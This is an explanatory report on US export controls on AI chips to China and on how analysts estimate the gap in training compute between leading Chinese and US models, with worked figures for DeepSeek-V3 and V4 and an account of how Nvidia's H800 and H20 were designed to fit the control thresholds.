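# Chinese and US AI training compute across the 2022, 2023 and 2025 chip export controls

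## Training compute, AI chips and the three rounds of control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the fast chips that companies use to train large AI models. The main restrictions came in three rounds, in October 2022, October 2023 and early 2025. From July 2025 the government let part of the trade resume, and in November 2026 it turned its attention to Chinese companies that rent the same chips in other countries. These measures are all export controls, which require the seller to get a government licence before the product may go to the buyer.

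*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the controls are about AI more than semiconductors, and that computing power, or "compute", is the right thing to measure. Training compute is the compute used to make a new model. The gap between the largest Chinese and the largest US training runs is therefore one test of whether the controls have had any effect.

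### From chips to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as billions of random numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The chips repeat this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months. The work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the training compute. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, as the number of these operations it performs per second.

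Four quantities multiply to give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × length of the run in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), would perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fourteen times as much.

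An AI chip is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once and has fast memory beside it. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the field use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

Developers keep making training runs bigger because bigger runs have kept producing better models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The growth comes from using more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain much of the difference. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a gain that buyers limited to older chips miss.

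A limit on chips could therefore limit training, but a developer with half the chips might get around it by running them for twice as long. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. That would take 58 days on 2,000 chips, or about six days on 20,000. Export controls therefore don't make a run of that size impossible for a company that already owns a few thousand good chips.

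Longer training runs, however, cannot keep up for long with a compute target that grows fivefold a year. Doubling the length of a run provides a one-time gain equal to about five months of growth. A developer who started with a three-month run and tried to keep pace on a fixed set of chips by training for longer would need a four-year run after less than two years. Better utilisation also helps, but only up to a limit, after which the developer needs more chips or faster ones.

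### Training and running a model

Inference is running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users' requests. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. Epoch AI earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

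The same holds in China. Allen points out that the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek V3, under $6 million, covers only the last, successful pretraining run. It excludes the hundreds of experiments before that run, the fine-tuning after it and all inference.

A country's stock of chips is thus a poor guide to its largest training run. A company that is short of chips can protect its biggest run by cutting experiments or serving fewer users, and a government can direct chips to one favoured developer. The CSIS paper projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the national totals were irrelevant because China needed only enough chips in one place for one developer to keep up. That may well be right for a single run, but it is less convincing for a developer's whole programme, given how much compute experiments take.

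Inference speed often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory, such as the H20 that Nvidia designed for China, can therefore be weak for training but very useful for serving customers.

### The regulator, the chipmakers and the developers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its two main methods. BIS sets technical thresholds and requires a licence to export products that exceed them. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which sellers may not ship specified goods without a licence. BIS claims authority over many foreign-made chips produced with US technology, software or equipment. Without that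 claim, the controls would have little effect, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips.

Nvidia, a California company, is the dominant designer of AI chips. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. The three rounds of controls mostly concerned Nvidia's chips, but after them the company was still the main supplier to Chinese AI. It held 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

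Its strongest Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose Ascend chips are made largely by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Huawei has been on the Entity List since the first Trump administration. Allen reported in April 2025 that immature software was keeping utilisation of Ascend chips low, so counting the chips overstates what they add to a training run.

Six Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent are large internet companies with their own data centres. DeepSeek grew out of a trading firm, High-Flyer, that already ran its own computing infrastructure. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, are start-ups. Larger companies have a big advantage when chips are scarce. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Tencent and Alibaba were among the best placed to cope with the latest restrictions,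 while start-ups like Moonshot might have to rent capacity from rivals.

On the US side, Epoch AI estimates the compute that five developers had at the end of 2025, for all purposes together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
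| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide, and for Google and Meta they mostly reflect uncertainty about how many of the parent company's chips go to its AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies.

### The timeline

The dates below come from BIS's published rules and the Congressional Research Service. The date for the newest rule comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

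| Date | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence for the fastest AI chips going to China, and will refuse most applications; the chip controls start on 21 October |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first rule; in force from 17 November |
| January 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and tighter checks on chip factories |
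| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a licence for China |
| From July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, and later the faster H200, under conditions |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a licence for chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to Chinese companies; in force from 19 November |

In the third round, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025, as that period ran out, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The sudden change for Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips came instead from a government notice to the company. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government had informed it of the H20 licence requirement on 9 April, citing the risk that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

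The reopening was also partial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter but had stopped shipping them by November 2026.

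Since 2022, BIS has also restricted exports of chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 it has restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These controls affect training more slowly, by limiting what Huawei and SMIC can produce.

### What the first rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave mainly military reasons for its October 2022 rule. In the rule, it wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions faster, run autonomous weapons systems and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS intended to limit China's ability to obtain the chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers further, for purposes contrary to US security and foreign policy.

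The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). In it, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, spoke of keeping sensitive technologies from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". A colleague mentioned China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The announcement gives no figure for the lead the United States wanted and does not mention training runs.

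The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the link to training explicit, arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. By January 2025, the concern was large general-purpose models. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in the Federal Register, said that advanced chips were necessary for developing these models because of the processing power required.

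Training compute is therefore a proxy for the official aim. An army can do a lot with models far smaller than the largest, so the controls could limit China's biggest training runs without preventing much of what concerned BIS in 2022.

### Why the effect is hard to see

The question is whether the gap in training compute between the leading US and Chinese runs widened after each round of controls. Several things make this hard to answer just by comparing figures from before and after each date.

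The rules take hold late. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's adapted chips had undercut the first rule, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Over about that year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China, across all products, exceeded $9 billion. BIS wrote that it had not given industry six months' notice in 2022 because Chinese buyers would have used the time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Chips that arrive before a deadline keep working after it, and a model trained on them may be released a year or more later.

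Chinese companies have also obtained computing power despite the controls. Allen's industry sources described large-scale smuggling of H100s by early 2024. Wang estimates that Chinese companies got roughly 30% of their AI computing power by renting it abroad, which they could do for most of the period. A fall in Nvidia's direct sales to China can therefore overstate the fall in the computing power Chinese developers have for training.

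US compute has also grown, so it is not a fixed baseline. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A Chinese developer that tripled its compute over those two years would have fallen behind OpenAI by a further factor of more than five, but nobody could tell from that ratio alone whether the cause was a missing export licence or a smaller budget. A steady ratio could also hide the effect of the controls, if Chinese developers would otherwise have been catching up. Estimates of individual training runs can show whether the gap widened, but working out how much of it the controls caused also requires a judgement about how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

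## How the gap in training compute is estimated

Developers seldom publish a model's training compute. Most available figures are estimates by outsiders, mainly Epoch AI, based on what developers have disclosed. They either calculate how many operations the model and its training data require, or work out how many the chips could have performed during training. For a few models, including DeepSeek-V3, enough information is public to do both.

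### Counting operations

For each token (a word or fragment of a word) that a language model reads, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass. For each layer of the model, the chips calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass did. That adds 4 FLOP, which makes 6 per parameter per token:

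training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters for DeepSeek's models, which are mixtures of experts. Such a model consists largely of many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, the active ones, for any one token, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts only those. Using the total would overstate V3's training compute 18-fold.

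### Counting chip-hours

The hardware method is the formula from the previous section with the number of chips and the length of the run combined into chip-hours:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

The chipmaker publishes the peak speed and the developer sometimes publishes the chip-hours, but utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs spread over many chips. Because of this uncertainty, it prefers to count operations when it can. The hardware method is most useful when a developer keeps the model's design secret but something is known about the cluster. For example, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

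### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gives the size of the model, the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and the chip-hours. Counting operations gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For the hardware method, the 2.788 million chip-hours already mentioned came from a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Of these, 2.664 million went to pre-training (the main run over the 14.8 trillion tokens), 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 to post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At full speed for every one of those hours, the cluster would have performed:

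2.788 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was 33%. Counting only the pre-training hours raises this to 35%, and is a fairer comparison because the 14.8 trillion tokens were used in pre-training.

This check is limited because utilisation is the one unknown and takes whatever value makes the two sides equal, but it does rule out some large errors. If DeepSeek had used three times the reported chip-hours, utilisation would have been about 11%, which is hard to believe of a team that had worked so hard on efficiency. If it had used a third of them, utilisation would have been about 100%, which no real run achieves. Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding part of the cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no evidence of underreporting in the published numbers and concluded that the chip-hours were, if anything, high for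 a model of this design.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported earlier. Measured utilisation was 38.9%, or 43.7% under a more generous counting method.

Their figure is higher than 35% because they counted more work per token, about 250 billion FLOP rather than the shortcut's 222 billion. The difference is probably mostly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The factor of 6 leaves out this work, which depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Using the higher count raises the 35% to 39% and the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An error of about 13% is small for this field.

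Utilisation also depends on which number format is used for the chip's peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16, and the chip's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of 23% using the 8-bit peak of what it assumed was a slower version of the chip. The run and the FLOP count are the same as before, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing the peak used to calculate it.

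Other Chinese runs may also have had lower utilisation than V3. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume a pre-training utilisation of 15–35%, lower than Epoch AI's usual range, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse bandwidth. V3's 35% is at the top of that range.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's larger 2026 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its training data as 33 trillion tokens. That is enough for an estimate without any knowledge of the hardware:

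6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the figure for V3. With V3's chips and utilisation, the run would have needed 7.9 million chip-hours. That is 160 days on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips, or 16 days on a cluster ten times the size.

The shortcut is a little less certain here. DeepSeek lengthened the training texts in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million, which adds attention computation, but it also redesigned attention so that long texts take much less compute. The figure also excludes post-training, which is a bigger omission for V4 than for V3.

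### Compute ratio and compute lag

The compute ratio is US training compute divided by Chinese training compute, for comparable leading runs at the same date. People often convert it into time, because "a year and a half behind" is easier to grasp than "a tenth of the compute". If training compute grows by a fixed factor each year, the compute lag is the number of years of growth that the ratio represents:

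compute lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual growth factor)

The answer depends on whose growth goes into the formula. In its January 2025 comparison, Epoch AI estimated annual growth of 2.9-fold for leading Chinese models and 4.8-fold for leading models from elsewhere. With these rates the same ratio gives quite different lags:

| Compute ratio | Lag at 2.9-fold growth (Chinese rate) | Lag at 4.8-fold growth (rate elsewhere) |
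| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 30 | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

If the lag is calculated from the growth rate of Chinese training compute, it is the time Chinese developers need to reach the leaders' current level, though the leaders will have advanced by then. It can also be calculated from the leaders' growth rate, which gives the time since the leaders were at the current Chinese level. Both methods are legitimate, so a writer can choose the one that makes the gap look larger or smaller. The lag can also lengthen while the ratio between the two levels of compute stays the same, because growth has slowed. The ratio is therefore safer for comparing the gap before and after a round of controls.

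The gap in training compute is different from the lag in what the models can do. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months on its capabilities index, ranging from four to 14 months. A Chinese developer that uses compute more efficiently, or learns from US models, can be much closer to US developers in capability than in compute.

### Epoch AI's China comparison of January 2025

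A compute ratio based on a single pair of models fluctuates with each release, so Epoch AI fitted trends to many models. It used a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025 and labelled a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters in mainland China. A joint Chinese and American project therefore counts as Chinese. Epoch AI grouped all other models as "not developed in China", so the comparison is between China and the rest of the world, although US companies built most of the largest models in the second group.

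Of the 2,361 models in the snapshot, 2,233 had both a publication date and a compute figure, and 485 of those were Chinese. Epoch AI dropped two Go-playing systems as outliers, along with models that were only fine-tuned versions of others. It then kept each model that ranked among the ten largest in its group when it came out, a filter called the "rolling top ten". Keeping only models that were the largest in their group at release would have been closer to the idea of a frontier, but would have left too few data points for a reliable trend. Finally, it kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

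The database had no compute figure for 11 important models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch AI inferred one for each from benchmark scores. According to its guide, Epoch AI takes models with known training compute, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute on a benchmark, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model whose compute is unknown. It repeats this over many benchmarks and checks how well the curves predict scores it has held back. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

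Epoch AI fitted the trends as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so each line represents a constant growth rate. It allowed each group either one line throughout or two lines that meet at a breakpoint, with or without an upward jump there. It tried every month as a possible breakpoint, as long as each line covered at least ten models. It chose among the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. When two versions scored almost the same, it preferred the one that better predicted data left out of the fit, and if those predictions were also close, the simpler one. It then repeated the whole process on 1,000 random resamples of the models (bootstrapping) to see how much the growth rates depended on which models were in the data.

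The preferred Chinese trend has a breakpoint in October 2021, and the trend for the rest of the world has none. Epoch AI also published what happens under other choices. The last column here divides one growth rate by the other, to show how fast the ratio between the groups grows:

| Choice | Growth a year, China | Growth a year, elsewhere | Growth of the ratio a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred fit, top ten | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 66% |
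| Largest model only | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 35% |
| Lowest BIC, no other test | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 23% |

The result also changes if a line can be fitted to as few as five models instead of ten. The trend for the rest of the world then has a breakpoint in late 2019 and a growth rate of 4.4-fold. Adding or removing the 11 inferred models made no noticeable difference.

Training compute grows faster for models outside China in every version of the estimate, so that finding looks solid, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The estimated lag also varies. China would need about two years to reach the level of the others under the preferred fit, and about a year and a half with 3.5-fold growth.

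A more basic limit for judging the export controls is that the method allows at most one change of slope per group, and the best Chinese fit puts it in 2021. The method could not have shown two further changes, even if the 2022 and 2023 rounds had each slowed Chinese training. It would also have missed a slowdown in the last few months of data, because each line needs ten models. The data stop before the 2025 round.

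### Missing models and wide error bars

Chinese developers often publish a model's size and its number of training tokens, while the leading US companies have mostly stopped doing so. Outsiders therefore know more about the training compute of Chinese models than about that of the leading US ones. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without a compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new base models for 2023 and has compute figures for 44 of them. If the models without figures include the largest US runs, the measured ratio of US to Chinese compute will be too low.

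Inferring the missing figures from benchmark scores also introduces a bias. If a US company has found a way to reach a given score with half the usual compute, the curve will put its compute at about twice the true figure, making the gap look too wide. Epoch AI itself advises against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

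Epoch AI says its database may still be missing more Chinese models than others, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. To reduce the problem, it used its full database instead of its list of notable models, which had tended to leave Chinese ones out. If Epoch AI overlooked a large Chinese training run, the gap would look wider than it is. It thinks the problem is limited near the frontier, which is plausible because a company that has trained a very large model usually wants people to know. But Epoch AI can only count public models, and a model enters the data when it is released, some time after its training.

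Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three grades, each standing for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The estimate for a model like V3, whose developer published the inputs, qualifies as "confident", while the one for GPT-4 is "speculative". If the errors are independent, the ratio between two "confident" estimates is accurate to within a factor of about 5, which at 4.8-fold annual growth is equivalent to about a year of lag in either direction. The ratio between a "speculative" US estimate and a "confident" Chinese one could be wrong by a factor of nearly 40, or more than two years of lag. Fitting a trend to dozens of models averages out much of this error, but doesn't remove a bias shared by all the estimates for one country.

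### Reinforcement learning and 8-bit arithmetic

The shortcut of 6 × active parameters × tokens covers pre-training. Since late 2024 developers have added a growing amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This stage was small at first, as in DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated R1's reinforcement learning by multiplying about 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gives about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI had to take the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work, and it warned that the total could easily be double the true figure.

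The earlier estimate of R1's training cost was probably too high. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, using 512 H800s (Jacobs, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*). At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that is 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the comparison therefore caused little error in early 2025.

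That may no longer be true. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The figure of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP excludes all of this training. If US companies now put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning than Chinese companies do, a ratio based on pre-training understates the gap. Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time than its FLOP count suggests, because much of it consists of generating text. Denain and Wu assume far lower utilisation for it than for pre-training.

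Low-precision arithmetic also makes FLOP a less reliable guide to how many chips were used. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This seems fair as a measure of how much training a model received, since *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that switching to 8 bits reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25% in DeepSeek's tests on smaller models. But switching can give a developer up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips. If Chinese developers switched earlier or more widely than US ones because they were shorter of chips, the gap in training compute would be smaller than the gap in hardware.

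### The share of research compute in final runs

All these estimates concern the final run. Denain and Wu worked out how much of a company's research and development (R&D) compute that run accounts for. Their evidence on China comes from Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, which both had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each company released, allowed a delay of one quarter between spending and release, and converted the FLOP into dollars at assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The dollar amounts in the last column follow from their shares:

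| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

By these figures, OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on total R&D compute but only 15 times as much on final training runs. It spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on total R&D compute and 18 times as much on final runs. Comparing only final runs therefore understates OpenAI's lead in the compute used to develop models. The two ratios probably differ somewhat less in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

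These estimates are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute comes from a rough guess for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. Z.ai's spending figure covers only services it bought from outside, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

A follower can see which of the leader's ideas worked, so one would expect it to spend proportionately less on experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The smaller Chinese developers are far behind in total compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

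## The H800 and the H20: chips designed to fit the rules

BIS publishes its thresholds, so Nvidia could design chips for China that the rules did not cover. The H800, designed after the 2022 rule, was nearly as good for training as Nvidia's best chip at the time, while the H20, designed after the 2023 rule, had less than a sixth of that best chip's speed.

### Two conditions in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the 2022 rule so that it covered a chip only if the chip met two conditions together:

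- interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), added up over all the chip's connections except those to its memory
- processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated as peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work in different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Exporters have to use the highest value the maker claims, but they can ignore "sparse" speeds. Nvidia often advertises these speeds, which are twice as high because the chip skips zeros.

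Nvidia's A100, its leading chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100. The chip therefore narrowly met both conditions. Its successor, the H100, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,824, and its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s.

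The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to bring only one of them below its threshold, and it chose the interconnect. The A800 is an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s, and the H800 is an H100 with NVLink cut to the same speed. The H800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server also counts towards the limit, but it adds at most 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but AI training does not.

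Nvidia did not reduce the H800's 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the chip could do more than three times as many operations per second as the A100, which the 2022 rule had just restricted. That rule set no speed limit for chips with a slow enough interconnect.

### Training over a slower interconnect

Within a server, H800s exchange data at less than half the rate of H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes how DeepSeek worked around this limit on its 2,048 H800s.

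Developers often train large models with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations across the eight chips in a server. The chips then have to combine partial results within every layer, which is slow over a weak NVLink, so DeepSeek avoided this method in training. It instead placed the model's experts on different chips and sent each token to the chips that held the experts it needed. Since many of those chips were in other servers, DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip.

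The network between servers was still the slowest link, moving 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, against 200 over NVLink. V3's 256 experts are typically spread over eight servers, and each token uses eight experts. If those were all in different servers, the token would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips could calculate on one batch of data while sending another.

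During DeepSeek's training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks handled communication instead of arithmetic. Freeing those blocks would have let the chip do at most 18% more arithmetic, and the true loss was probably smaller, because an H100 would also have needed some blocks for communication. The 38.9% utilisation that DeepSeek measured is normal for a large run. The slower interconnect seems to have required a lot of engineering without slowing training much, though a less skilled team may well have lost more speed.

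The number of chips was a bigger constraint. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand because of what it called "policy and regulatory constraints".

### The thresholds of October 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test from its definition of advanced chips. It told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the published definition has only two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

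TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

TPP is the 2022 performance score with a clearer definition. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and BIS counts the area of all logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors.

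BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each below the TPP limit, into something as powerful as a restricted one. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called these "chiplet workarounds". For data-centre chips going to China, the rule has two levels of control:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
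| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, or a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, or a licence |

Under the notice procedure, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review a planned export and can refuse it. The rule does not cover chips designed for other uses, such as gaming, if their TPP is below 4,800.

The H800's slow interconnect no longer exempted it from the controls. Its TPP is 15,824, the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit. The A800's TPP of 4,992 also exceeds the limit. Even a gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded it. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, calculate the card's TPP as 5,285 and note that Nvidia soon made a slower version, the RTX 4090D, for China.

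### How narrowly the H20 passes

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November 2023 that Nvidia already had samples of a replacement, the H20. BIS had announced the new rule 23 days earlier.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives the H20's peak speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same TPP:

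148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is:

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 therefore falls outside every row of the table. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 that would put it in the third row, and a peak speed of 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148 trillion would have been enough to reach that. To be in the fourth row, it would need a density of 3.2, about 10% higher than it has. Nvidia could sell the H20 to most Chinese customers without even notifying BIS.

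The H20 fits the rules partly because its die is large. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* that the H20 has 41% fewer active cores than the top H100. Its peak speed is 85% lower, so Nvidia must also have cut each remaining core's speed to about a quarter of the H100's. BIS's definition of density counts the whole die, including the parts that Nvidia switched off. A new die with the same speed but an area under 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2 and been in the fourth row.

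With the interconnect test gone, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB/s NVLink. Neither rule limited memory. The table has Nvidia's published figures for the server versions of the chips, without sparsity:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
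| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
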